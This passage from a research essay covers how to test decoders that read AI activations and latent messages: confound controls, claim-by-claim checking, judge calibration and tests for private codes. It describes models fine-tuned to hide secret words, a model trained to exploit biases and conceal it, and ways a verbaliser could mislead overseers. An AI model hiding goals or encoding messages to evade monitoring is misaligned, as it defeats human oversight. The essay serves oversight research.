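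Another test used 20 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. An overseer could not rely on answers that are wrong four times out of five, but text inversion does not easily explain the fivefold improvement, because the prompts did not contain the word.

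Holding the text fixed makes the argument stronger. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied a verbaliser trained on an original model, unchanged, to three fine-tuned copies, each hiding a different word. All three copies processed the same text, but the verbaliser gave a different answer for each, which it could not have done by recovering the text alone.

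Activations taken from the model's reply may also reflect hints the model has written. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) addresses this with a condition in which the model must write controlled or uninformative text. A tester of latent messages can do something similar by fine-tuning several copies of a sender to hold different beliefs, giving them identical inputs, holding their public statements fixed, and comparing the decoder's readings of their messages.

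### What the transcript already settles

These successes all concern facts about the sender that its transcript does not contain. For facts that the transcript does settle, there is a mathematical limit on what any decoder can add. Let $Y$ be such a fact, for example which pump the log records as failed. Let $T$ be the transcript, $M$ the message and $R$ the reading. The sender computes $M$ from $T$ using its weights, and the decoder computes $R$ from $M$. Assume that the weights of both models, and any random choices they make, are independent of the conversation. Then the only route by which information about $Y$ can reach the reading is

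$$Y \to T \to M \to R$$

The data-processing inequality says that no step in such a chain can add information about $Y$. So

$$I(Y; R) \le I(Y; M) \le I(Y; T) = H(Y)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ before anyone has read anything. For someone who already has the transcript, no uncertainty remains, and a reading cannot remove more than there is:

$$0 \le I(Y; R \mid T) \le H(Y \mid T) = 0$$

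*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves this for explanations of activations, and the same steps apply to a latent message. With six equally likely pumps, $H(Y)$ is $\log_2 6$, or about 2.58 bits. An overseer who has only the public list gains all 2.58 bits from a perfect reading, while one who has the log gains none.

Real decoders fall far short of this ceiling. Denamganaï had a language model pick the true description of a conversation from a set of close but false alternatives. When the model was given the transcript, its gain over the floor was 92 to 100%. When it was given an autoencoder's explanation of one activation instead, the gain was 12% for one target model and about 25% for the other.

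The limit does not apply to facts that depend on the sender's weights, such as a secret word or a disposition acquired in fine-tuning, or whether a hint in the prompt caused an answer. An overseer who knew the weights could in principle compute every activation from the transcript and would learn nothing more from seeing them. Most overseers cannot do that calculation in their heads, and many will not have the weights, so they can learn something new from the activations.

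The inequality also doesn't account for effort. Karvonen and colleagues tested one model that received secret instructions in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Anyone with the transcript could have decoded the string, so the oracle added no information in the mathematical sense. It could still have helped an overseer who had thousands of transcripts and didn't know which ones contained encoded text. A fair test of this benefit would compare the oracle with a text monitor that has the same time and budget.

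### Overseers who have only the message

Some overseers will have no transcript, perhaps because the sender belongs to another company, its private notes are confidential, or the system stored only the vectors. Text inversion is useful to these overseers. A decoder that recovers the log from a cache gives them the pump number, the day and anything else in the log, so claim 3 is true for them even if the decoder has learned nothing about the sender's reasoning.

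*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a system designed to invert activations into text. One model rebuilds the source text from an activation, and a separate model answers questions from the rebuilt text alone. This makes mistakes easier to trace. If the pump number is wrong in the rebuilt text, the error came from the inverter, but if it is wrong only in the answer, the error came from the question-answering model.

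The overseer can conclude from a recovered log that the sender was told pump 4 failed, but not that the sender believes it, because the sender may have read the entry and dismissed it.

The developer therefore has to say which overseer a claim is for. If the decoder scores 90%, a model with the public text scores 25%, and a model with the transcript scores 98%, the decoder would be very valuable to an overseer without the transcript and probably pointless for one with it.

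### Topic, length and difficulty

A confound can survive all of these comparisons because it may be something nobody would think to read from the text. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) gives the example of a decoder that identifies a person's gender from a brain scan. Men's intracranial volume is about 15% larger on average, so a decoder can do well from overall size without detecting any difference in the brain's structure.

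Whether a confound matters depends on the claim. Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, showed that decoding methods can admit confounds that older brain imaging methods eliminate. In a passage quoted by Discover Magazine, they limit their concern to claims such as "Brain region A represents information X", and do not object to the claim that a region can predict a behaviour. Likewise, an alarm that predicts sabotage from message length may be useful while the pattern lasts, but it would be wrong to present its output as a reading of the sender's plan.

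The older methods average the difference between two conditions over many people. If one task is harder for half of them and easier for the other half, the effects of difficulty cancel out. They don't cancel out when a decoder is trained separately on each person, because its accuracy doesn't depend on the direction of the difference. The decoder can use "harder" as the clue for one person and "easier" for another, and both will raise the average accuracy. Todd and colleagues found that reaction times, which vary with difficulty, had confounded their own attempt to decode which rule a person was following.

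The same could happen with latent messages. Suppose two senders write longer messages when they distrust a supplier, and two others write shorter ones. Across all four senders, the average length is the same for trusted and distrusted suppliers, so a tester who checks only the average will miss the difference. A decoder trained on each sender separately could still score well on all four from length alone, so the tester should check that length is balanced within each sender.

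The usual methods for removing a confound after the data have been collected can distort the decoder's score. Snoek and colleagues tested two, including post hoc counterbalancing, in which the researcher discards examples until the confound no longer correlates with the target. This made decoders look better than they were, because the discarded examples tended to be hard to classify.

The alternative, confound regression, uses a fitted line to predict each feature from the confound, then subtracts the prediction. When Snoek and colleagues did this on the whole dataset before cross-validation, scores came out too low, sometimes significantly below chance. In the extreme case where the confound matches the label exactly, the subtraction gives both classes the same average on every feature over the whole dataset. Any feature that is slightly higher for class A in the training part must then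 be slightly lower for class A in the test part, so the decoder learns differences that are reversed in the test part. The bias disappeared when they fitted the regression separately in each round of cross-validation.

*Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) showed that this remedy can put information about the confound into the features if the decoder is nonlinear. For example, if a feature takes only whole numbers and the regression subtracts 0.3 from one group's values and 0.1 from the other's, the digits after the decimal point reveal the group.

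One demonstration of the danger used the right answer itself as the confound, so regressing it out should have made prediction harder. Instead, on data about bank customers, the regression raised the AUC of a small decision tree from 0.75 to 0.98. When the features were first shuffled to destroy any real information, the AUC was 0.48 without the regression and 0.99 with it. This kind of leakage could also affect decoders of latent messages, because many are nonlinear networks and models often store their vectors in low-precision number formats.

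It is better to balance topic, length and difficulty when writing the test episodes. If that is impossible, the tester can fit the regression on the training data alone and repeat the analysis with shuffled features. A score above chance on shuffled features indicates leakage, though Hamdan and colleagues found that a score at chance does not always rule it out. A simpler check is to train a small classifier on the suspected confounds alone and compare its score with the decoder's.

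The following comparisons should use the same questions and the same held-out episodes as the decoder's main test.

| What to run | If the decoder does no better | If the decoder does clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| A strong language model with the public text | The reading adds nothing to the public text | The reading helps an overseer who has only the public text |
| The same model with the sender's transcript | An overseer who has the transcript does not need the decoder for these questions | The decoder reads something about the sender's weights, or makes the transcript easier to use |
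| A separate model with text recovered from the message | Text inversion can explain the score | The decoder uses something that the recovered text lacks |
| The decoder on a sender that never learned the fact | The decoder's own knowledge can explain the score | The reading depends on what the sender learned |
| A small classifier given only topic, length and difficulty | Those confounds can explain the score | Those confounds do not explain the whole score |
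| A linear probe trained for the same question | A simpler tool gives the same answer | The decoder extracts something that the probe does not |

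## Checking free-text readings statement by statement

The tests so far work best when a decoder answers a question that has a known answer. A decoder that writes freely, such as a natural language autoencoder, makes several statements, often about things nobody asked. Some may be true, some too vague to be wrong, and some invented. A single verdict on the whole text doesn't show which statements are which, and it depends on the judge. One judge may accept a reading because the topic is right, while another rejects it because one name is wrong.

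Suppose the decoder in the pump example writes: "This is a maintenance record. Pump 4 failed on Tuesday because of a worn seal. The agent is about to recommend a shutdown." The sender's log records the failure and the day but not the cause. To score this reading, a tester has to split it into separate statements and check each one.

### Splitting a reading and judging the parts

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for autoencoders. A language model receives the source text and the explanation, and splits the explanation into claims that each assert one thing. It labels a claim "supported" if the source states or implies it, "contradicted" if the source is incompatible with it, and "unsupported" otherwise. For the first two labels, it must quote the passage it relied on. The assertion risk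 is the share of claims labeled contradicted or unsupported.

In one example, the source text gives Jonn Hart as a stage name and Di'Jonn Grizzell as the man's real name. The explanation correctly describes the sentence as revealing someone's real name, but the names it supplies are Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

The pump reading splits into five statements. The table assumes that the six pumps are equally likely across the test episodes, and that the five weekdays are too.

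| Statement | Verdict from the log | Episodes where it is true | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is a maintenance record | Supported | All | 0 bits |
| Pump 4 failed | Supported | 1 in 6 | 2.6 bits |
| The failure was on Tuesday | Supported | 1 in 5 | 2.3 bits |
| A worn seal caused it | Unsupported | | |
| The agent is about to recommend a shutdown | The log cannot settle it | | |

The last column is a score for vagueness. Denamganaï measures how informative a statement $c$ is by

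$$I(c) = -\log_2 \mu(c)$$

where $\mu(c)$ is the share of cases in which the statement is true. (The base 2 gives the result in bits.) A statement that is true of every episode earns nothing, however often the judge marks it as supported.

A decoder can become more accurate by making vaguer claims, so vagueness needs its own score. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded an autoencoder for verifiably true claims and penalised it for false ones. When they did this throughout training, the readings became vague and hedgy. They got better results by adding the reward for only 50 steps, after 500 steps of normal training. The share of true claims rose substantially and most other scores held up, but the autoencoder became less likely to report concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations.

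The shutdown statement needs a label that Lek and colleagues' scheme lacks. Under their rules it would count as unsupported, like the worn seal, because it isn't in the log. They say they measure whether the source text supports a statement, not whether an explanation describes the model's computation. But statements about what a model plans or suspects are the main reason to read its activations. A tester should count these statements separately and look for other evidence for them, such as what the agent does next.

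Statements from one reading tend to be right or wrong together, so the tester should average them within each reading and treat the episode as the unit of analysis, as with repeated messages. The tester should also have the judge check each reading against another episode's log. Generic statements such as "This is a maintenance record" will pass there too, so the share of statements that pass is the baseline the decoder's score must exceed.

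Lek and colleagues separate specific readings from generic ones in another way. For example, the two texts might be "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A language model answers "Who lent the book?" twice, seeing only the explanation of the right text the first time and only the explanation of the other text the second time. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability it gives the correct answer to the second. If those are 0.8 and 0.2, the score is $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$. An explanation that mentions only that a book was lent scores zero.

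### Checking the judge

A few hundred readings can contain thousands of statements, so a language model usually judges them, and its mistakes directly affect the decoder's score. Denamganaï ran several checks that a tester can copy.

When asked whether a transcript supported a given account, a small judge rejected true accounts if the question was worded strictly and accepted false ones if it was worded loosely. For example, it accepted an account of a time-travelling adventure for a conversation about a reality-shifting one. Asking which of two accounts was correct worked better, but the judge tended to choose whichever came first. Given two true accounts, it chose the same one in both orders only 28% of the time. Denamganaï therefore kept a false account for the test only if the judge chose the true one over it in both orders.

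A judge may also ignore the evidence and go by how the statements sound. To test this, Denamganaï added "It mentions zorblax" to the correct account and a matching line to the evidence. Judges that read the evidence should then choose the correct account almost every time, and they did, scoring 0.976 and 0.990 out of 1. Language models also tend to favour text written by models from their own family, so Denamganaï repeated the test with a judge related to the model that had written the accounts, and the scores hardly changed.

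The tester should still label a sample of statements by hand. If the judge accepts a share $t$ of the true statements and a share $f$ of the false ones, and accepts a share $q$ overall, the share that is really true is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

In another of Denamganaï's checks, a judge accepted 84% of accounts of the right conversation and 8% of accounts of other conversations. If those were its values of $t$ and $f$, it would score a poor decoder almost correctly but underrate a good one. An observed 30% would correspond to a true 29%, but an observed 70% would correspond to a true 82%.

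### How often the statements are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scored the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller Claude model extracted the checkable statements from the readings and judged them against the text. The text supported 64% of statements about themes, 28% of those about named entities, and 24% of those about details such as quotations. Most of the false statements were related to the text, like the wrongly named king in the earlier example. If an overseer finds "pump 4" in such a reading and has no other evidence, they should therefore assume the number is probably wrong.

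Autoencoders for smaller models do worse. In the four released ones that Lek and colleagues tested, 76 to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, and those claims made up more than half of the explanations' text. Yet a language model that saw only the explanations could pick the true continuation of the source text from ten candidates 97 to 99% of the time. The explanations therefore contained plenty of information about the source text, even though most of their claims were unsupported or contradicted.

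It is unclear whether longer training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved. An index combining the two correlated with the reconstruction score at 0.78 to 0.96. Better reconstruction therefore failed to prevent confabulation, but the correlation doesn't show that it caused confabulation, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

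An overseer who can't check a statement directly may look at whether it recurs across nearby tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their autoencoder on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims in the final explanation were more likely to be true if they had also appeared at earlier tokens. However, the verbaliser can repeat a mistake, because neighbouring activations are similar and it reads them all.

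A strict repetition rule would also discard true statements. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, explanations for the secret-word models stated the hidden word at only 14 to 27% of positions. Bazzani and Mossing found that these words appeared mostly at the start of the model's reply, whereas hints that a model had knowingly made something up were spread about evenly over the made-up passage. How much repetition to require therefore depends on the content, and the tester should set it using development episodes.

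The reconstructor can be used to test a statement by deleting it and measuring how much harder the activation is to rebuild, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it a weak verifier. They found that deleting a true statement made rebuilding harder on average, but the results for individual texts were noisy. Deleting a false statement also did more damage if the statement was related to the topic.

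Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, likewise judges separately whether each claim is true of the activation and grounded in it. The test reverses one claim at a time and counts the claim as grounded if the reconstruction score falls by at least a set amount. According to Denamganaï, about 2% of the salient claims passed at a threshold of 0.05. In most cases, reversing a claim apparently lowered the score only slightly.

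### Why a false text can reconstruct well

The usual reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ the version rebuilt from the text, and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. If the average squared distance is 0.6 between $h$ and $\bar{h}$ and 0.15 between $h$ and $\hat{h}$, the FVE is 0.75.

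The reconstructor needs a text that distinguishes this activation from others, and a false text can do that. A host who points out "the man drinking champagne" can direct a guest to the right person even if the glass holds sparkling water. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training similarly allows a sentence to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

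Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can close this gap. For example, if a trained autoencoder's verbaliser swaps the words "agree" and "refuse" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reconstructing, the score stays the same even though the swap changes what the text says.

| | Original pair | Pair with swapped words |
|---|---|---|
| What the overseer reads | "The buyer will refuse." | "The buyer will agree." |
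| What the reconstructor works from | "The buyer will refuse." | "The buyer will refuse." |
| Rebuilt activation | $\hat{h}$ | $\hat{h}$ |
| FVE over all activations | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With $V$ for the verbaliser, $R$ for the reconstructor and $\sigma$ for the swap,

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

The swap and its reversal cancel out, so the rebuilt activations and the score don't change. But every statement the overseer reads about agreeing or refusing is now backwards. The same argument applies to any reversible rewriting of the texts. An FVE of 0.75, or even 0.99, is therefore compatible with readings that mislead the overseer.

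The proof doesn't show that training produces such swaps. Autoencoders are first trained to imitate plain English summaries, which puts little pressure on them to swap two common words. Denamganaï also notes that reconstruction and usefulness might still be correlated among the autoencoders people train in practice.

An experiment that Denamganaï describes suggests that an autoencoder can reach a high FVE even when most of its statements are implausible. Researchers trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B in the normal way and another that began by imitating deliberately false descriptions. After the full training, the second reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal one, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its statements plausible, against 7.6%. Training for reconstruction had raised the second autoencoder's share of plausible statements only slightly, from 0.08%, and had lowered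 the normal one's from 21%. The experiment used one small model, and even the normal autoencoder did badly, so the gap might differ for a better one. Still, the result means that a high FVE can't be taken as proof that an autoencoder's statements are true.

A true statement can also fail to improve a reconstruction score. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A text that truthfully narrows this to "north or south" halves the possibilities, but these two directions cancel when averaged, so the best possible reconstructor has the same expected error as it would with no text.

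Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the text and a noisy copy of the activation, and rewards texts that help it remove the noise. Now "north or south" helps, because it rules out directions that the noisy copy leaves open. On three models, this kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward still favours predicting the activation over being right about the source.

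A decoder's readings can become less useful during training while its reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether readings named a plausible technique for a maths problem the model was solving, and whether they revealed the period when a book was written. Both scores improved for about the first 100 training steps and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving. A developer who picks the version with the highest FVE may pass over a more useful one.

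### Looking for private codes

If the verbaliser and reconstructor shared a private code, the overseer would read the wrong message. The standard test is to rewrite each explanation without changing its meaning and check whether the reconstructor can still use it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change reduced the FVE only slightly, and the reduction did not grow during training. Shortening the explanations to two or three sentences, or removing contradictory statements, caused much larger drops. But these edits also remove information, so the drops aren't clear evidence of a code.

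Paraphrasing would expose the two-word swap above. If an outside model turned "The buyer will agree" into "The buyer will accept", the altered reconstructor would leave "accept" unchanged and rebuild the wrong activation. Translating the text into French would also expose the swap, but shuffling its paragraphs would not. None of these three tests would detect a code that reversed every expression for accepting and refusing in every language. They also can't detect a plain falsehood, because a faithful paraphrase of a false statement is still false.

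Denamganaï measured how much rewording an explanation damages the reconstruction, on a scale where 0 is no damage and 1 is as bad as using an explanation of a different activation. The median paraphrase scored 0.021. Scrambling the word order scored 0.152, so the reconstructor depends much more on word order than on exact vocabulary. But 5% of the paraphrases scored above 0.25, and nobody could have identified them by reading the text.

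A stricter test is to use a reconstructor from a different model's autoencoder. Denamganaï gave such a reconstructor explanations written for another model and had it use them to pick out true accounts of conversations. With Qwen's explanations, the outside reconstructor did as well as Qwen's own. With Gemma's, its gain over the floor was about 12 percentage points lower than that of Gemma's own reconstructor, at least when the accounts kept their original wording. The two halves of Gemma's autoencoder apparently share some conventions that an outside reconstructor misses.

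### Ranking a true account against close rivals

Scoring statements one by one shows how often a reading is wrong, but an overseer often needs to decide between specific possibilities. A reading with many errors could still help if it got right the fact that distinguishes them. Denamganaï's comparison of explanations with transcripts tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with 96 real conversations and on Gemma-3-12B with 93.

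For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, such as the topic or what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight altered versions, each changing one or two claims. For example, a request to fix a Python function might become one to fix a JavaScript function. A judge read the autoencoder's explanation of one activation, taken near the end of the conversation, and chose the account that best fitted it. The score was the share of altered versions that the true account ranked above, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

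The judge could partly succeed without any evidence, because edited accounts sometimes sound edited. Given an explanation from a different conversation, it still scored 0.563 on the Qwen set. With the right explanation it scored 0.615, so its gain over the floor was

$$\frac{0.615 - 0.563}{1 - 0.563} \approx 12\%$$

For Gemma the gain was about twice as large, but the same judge gained over 90% from the transcript. Even a small model trained only to detect whether one text implies another gained 63% from the Qwen transcripts.

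The readings did much better when the false options were true accounts of other conversations. Nearly all the methods that used Qwen's activation or its explanation then gained 58 to 74%. So the readings contained enough to identify the right conversation, but not enough to distinguish a true account of it from a slightly false one. For example, a reading might show that a conversation was about a pump-room episode but not which pump failed.

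The details may have been lost before the explanation was written. A linear probe on the same Qwen activation gained only 17%, and 5% after the true account was reworded, so a single activation may hold few details that a simple reader can recover. A latent message made of many vectors could hold more. The transcript's score was near-perfect partly because Denamganaï kept only rivals that a judge with the transcript had rejected.

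Twin episodes offer a cleaner way to build this test for latent messages. In the locker example, the tester can write four accounts that differ only in the code, such as "The locker opens with KELVO" and "The locker opens with MIRAT". Each account is true for only one of the four twins, so a judge that always picks the most natural-sounding one does no better than chance.

### Whether a hint caused the answer

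All of those accounts concern facts that an overseer could establish from the transcript without a decoder. Decoding why the model did something is harder and more useful. Denamganaï tested one such case by giving the two models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a professor's opinion or what looked like a hidden grading function. The models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning.

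The model also answered each question without a hint. If it chose B without the hint but D when the hint pointed to D, the hint had caused the answer. In a matching control, the same hint pointed to B instead, and the model still chose B. Both transcripts show a hint naming a letter and the model choosing that letter, so you need the run without the hint to distinguish them.

A linear probe could often separate the two cases from the activation just before the answer. Its AUC was 0.73 and 0.72 on the two question sets for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. The autoencoders' readings at the same point described the question and its topic. None of the 465 Qwen readings or 630 Gemma readings mentioned a hint, and no method that used the readings gained more than 8% over its floor.

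The probe may also have used a shortcut. Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the control hints usually pointed to a right one, so a probe that could tell right options from wrong ones could score well without detecting anything about the model's reasons. On questions that Qwen got wrong either way, where this shortcut is useless, the probe still scored 0.84, though from only 14 questions. Denamganaï also chose the token position because the probe did best there on Qwen, which biases the Qwen scores upward. The Gemma scores don't have this bias, because Denamganaï reused the position without searching again.

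Reading the activation at the hint itself would not have solved the problem, because Qwen's explanations there repeated the hint's content whether or not the hint had changed the answer. An overseer could have taken such a reading as evidence that the hint influenced the answer, when it showed only that the hint was in the prompt.

Bazzani and Mossing tried a related task in which a black square marked the correct option in 30 questions and a wrong option in the next question. Readings became better at revealing whether the square had misled the model during the first 100 training steps, but neither further training nor any of the researchers' attempted improvements helped after that. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Denamganaï's probe results point to another explanation, at least for the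 professor's opinion and similar hints: the activation contained the information, but the autoencoder did not put it into words.

### Readings as hypotheses

The best argument for free-text readings is that they can be useful without being taken as true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for their themes, using them to generate hypotheses, and confirming the hypotheses by other means.

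The clearest case involves early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One reply was in Russian, to a message that mentioned vodka. The readings referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne", which suggests that the word hadn't triggered the switch. Across five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the readings mentioned the eventual language well before the reply and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

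The readings suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected that the cause was faulty training examples, with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The conclusion rests on those examples, so it holds even if many statements in the readings were false.

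Another case shows how to treat a more alarming statement. The researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum that equals 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Some readings referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore took them as a sign that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate method that traces which internal features contribute to an output supported a simpler account, in which the model had worked out 491 early on and relied on that more than on the tool.

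Case studies like these are selected successes, so they don't show how many promising readings fail to produce a finding. An auditing test with a known answer is better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate the model trained on documents about the fictional Oxford study. That model had learned to exploit the biases described in the documents and to hide this. Agents with the autoencoder could find the root cause of this behavior without access to the training data, which agents using earlier tools had not reliably done.

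The advantage was narrower than that result suggests. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the Oxford documents, found those documents almost at once and got no benefit from the autoencoder. The autoencoder also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents discovered. The researchers thought the earlier grading rules undervalued evidence from a model's internals, so they had changed the rules to give it more credit, which may be fair but favours the autoencoder.

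Bazzani and Mossing provide evidence that readings can reveal information a model fails to report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language. For nearly all of the 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen3-8B was more accurate from a few autoencoder readings than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so an overseer with the text and a stronger model would have gained little from the readings.

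Auditors already use readings as leads. Bazzani and Mossing report that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used them to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. To find out how good such leads are, a tester can have investigators write down every hypothesis they take from a reading before they check it, so that the failures are counted too. A second group should do the same for the same number of hours, using the transcript and a strong language model instead of readings. If the decoder is useful, the first group will confirm more hypotheses, or at least some that the second group never thought of.

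## Checking that the receiver uses the content that was read

Even if every statement in a reading is true, the receiver may have based its decision on something else. Neuroscientists have long argued about a similar difference between the information an experimenter can decode from a brain area and what the brain does with that information.

### What an experimenter can decode and what the brain uses

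Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise an inference that they call the decoder's dictum. According to the dictum, if an experimenter can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. To represent something, in their sense, a pattern must carry information about it and play a part in the system because of that information. They reconstruct the reasoning behind the dictum roughly as follows:

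1. Decoding reveals information that is latent in neural activity.
2. If groups of neurons encode information, some procedure must be able to decode it.
3. A brain state represents something if it carries information about it in a format that the brain can use.
4. A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of its inputs, much as a single neuron could, so it resembles the brain's own way of decoding.
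5. Therefore, if a linear classifier can decode something from a pattern, the pattern probably represents it.

The fourth step is the weak one, because linear classifiers, though they may resemble neurons, are also "informationally greedy". They exploit any difference between conditions, whether or not the brain does. For example, they can decode the tilt of a striped pattern from fMRI recordings of V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision. The columns of cells that encode tilt are only about 2 mm across, and a typical voxel is wider than that, so researchers have proposed several competing explanations of how the decoding works. The paper cites Seymour and colleagues, who decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but 65% from V5/MT+, the area that specialises in motion.

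Ritchie and colleagues cite examples from influential studies and reviews to answer defenders of the dictum who might say that no working scientist reasons this way. Both sides define representation by use. Among decoding researchers, for example, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) require that activity serve to convey information to other regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. The two sides disagree about whether decoding accuracy is evidence of such use.

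Restricting the dictum to the areas with the highest accuracy doesn't help, because the motion result would then point to the wrong area. Low accuracy doesn't show that an area lacks the information, either. In monkeys, Dubois and colleagues could not decode face identity from fMRI in areas where single neurons strongly encode it.

A better reply connects decoding with behaviour. Williams and colleagues asked people to tell shapes apart and decoded the shape category from two brain areas. In one, the lateral occipital complex, decoding worked only on trials the person got right. This is some evidence that the information there guided the answers, but Ritchie and colleagues still consider it insufficient. An area can carry information that correlates with what the brain uses even if nothing reads it from there. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of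 representation in neuroscience*, give the example of activity that spills into a neighbouring area with no role in the task. They therefore treat functionality, meaning use elsewhere in the brain, as separate from how much information a response carries.

Many decoders of latent messages are fine-tuned copies of the receiver, but the receiver still may not be able to use everything the decoder can read. Fine-tuning teaches the decoder to extract information that the receiver may never have learned to use.

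### Signalling without listening

AI researchers ran into this problem when they trained agents to invent their own signals. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two conditions for communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that a message changes the receiver's behaviour.

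Researchers trained pairs of small agents to play games in which a table of payoffs, redrawn every round, set the reward for each combination of actions. The agents exchanged symbols before acting, and some learned to signal their next action clearly. In the smallest games, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was 0.202. The researchers then trained new agents while replacing every message with a random one before delivery, so receivers could learn nothing from the messages. The mutual information was still 0.198.

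The agents had signalled by accident, because the same layers of the network computed both the action and the message, and traces of the action leaked into the message. When the researchers used separate networks, the figure fell to 0.028. They also changed the messages sent to the original agents, which had almost no effect on the receiving agent's choice in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. A decoder could therefore have read an agent's intentions correctly from these messages even though the other agent mostly ignored them.

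This kind of accident is even more likely with latent messages because they consist of the sender's internal states, which will contain traces of a plan whether or not any receiver uses them.

To test whether the receiver uses a message, the tester has to change the message within a single episode and see what the receiver does differently. Comparing messages with the receiver's actions across many episodes is a poor test. Suppose the sender always announces its action truthfully and the receiver always chooses the best response. If the payoffs vary at random from episode to episode, the best response to the same message keeps changing, so the receiver's actions will look unrelated to the messages even though it uses every one.

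Blanking the message is as unreliable a test for a receiver as for a decoder. Lowe and colleagues warn that the unfamiliar input may itself cause the failure. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, replacing the sender's cache with zeros lowered the receiver's accuracy on medical exam questions by 14.7 percentage points, while replacing it with the cache from a different question lowered it by 0.4. The receiver needed a well-formed cache, but its accuracy hardly depended on which question the cache came from.

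### Four messages for the same receiver

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, turn these ideas into a procedure. They fix the receiver's weights, text and settings, and change only the message, just before it enters the receiver. The receiver gets each of the following in turn:

- no message ($0$);
- an other-example message ($\text{oth}$), which the sender produced for a different problem of similar length;
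- a self-generated message ($\text{self}$), which the receiver produces for the current problem with the same amount of computation;
- the true message ($\text{cur}$), which the sender produced for the current problem.

Earlier tests gave other-example messages to the decoder. Here they go to the receiver, and no decoder is involved.

Let $P$ be the receiver's probabilities for its next token and $U$ its accuracy. Subscripts on $P$ and $U$ show which message the receiver got. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is 0 when they match. A bar means an average over problems.

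| Quantity | Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling (PS) | $I(M_{\text{cur}}; X)$ | Information in the true message about a fact $X$ concerning the sender, such as whether its own answer is right |
| Positive listening (PL) | $\bar{D}(P_{\text{cur}}, P_0)$ | How much the presence of a message changes the receiver's predictions |
| Causal influence of communication (CIC) | $\bar{D}(P_{\text{cur}}, P_{\text{oth}})$ | How much the predictions depend on which message it is |
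| Content-attributable gain (CAG) | $\bar{U}_{\text{cur}} - \bar{U}_{\text{oth}}$ | Accuracy gained from content about the current problem |
| Self-substitution gap (SSG) | $\bar{U}_{\text{cur}} - \bar{U}_{\text{self}}$ | Accuracy gained from having a separate sender |

The total effect of a message on accuracy then splits into the effect of receiving any well-formed message and the effect of its content:

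$$\bar{U}_{\text{cur}} - \bar{U}_0 = (\bar{U}_{\text{oth}} - \bar{U}_0) + (\bar{U}_{\text{cur}} - \bar{U}_{\text{oth}})$$

Zhang and Emu applied this to LatentMAS, the system that passes whole caches between agents, on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. With Qwen3-4B, in percentage points,

$$-1.00 = -6.17 + 5.17$$

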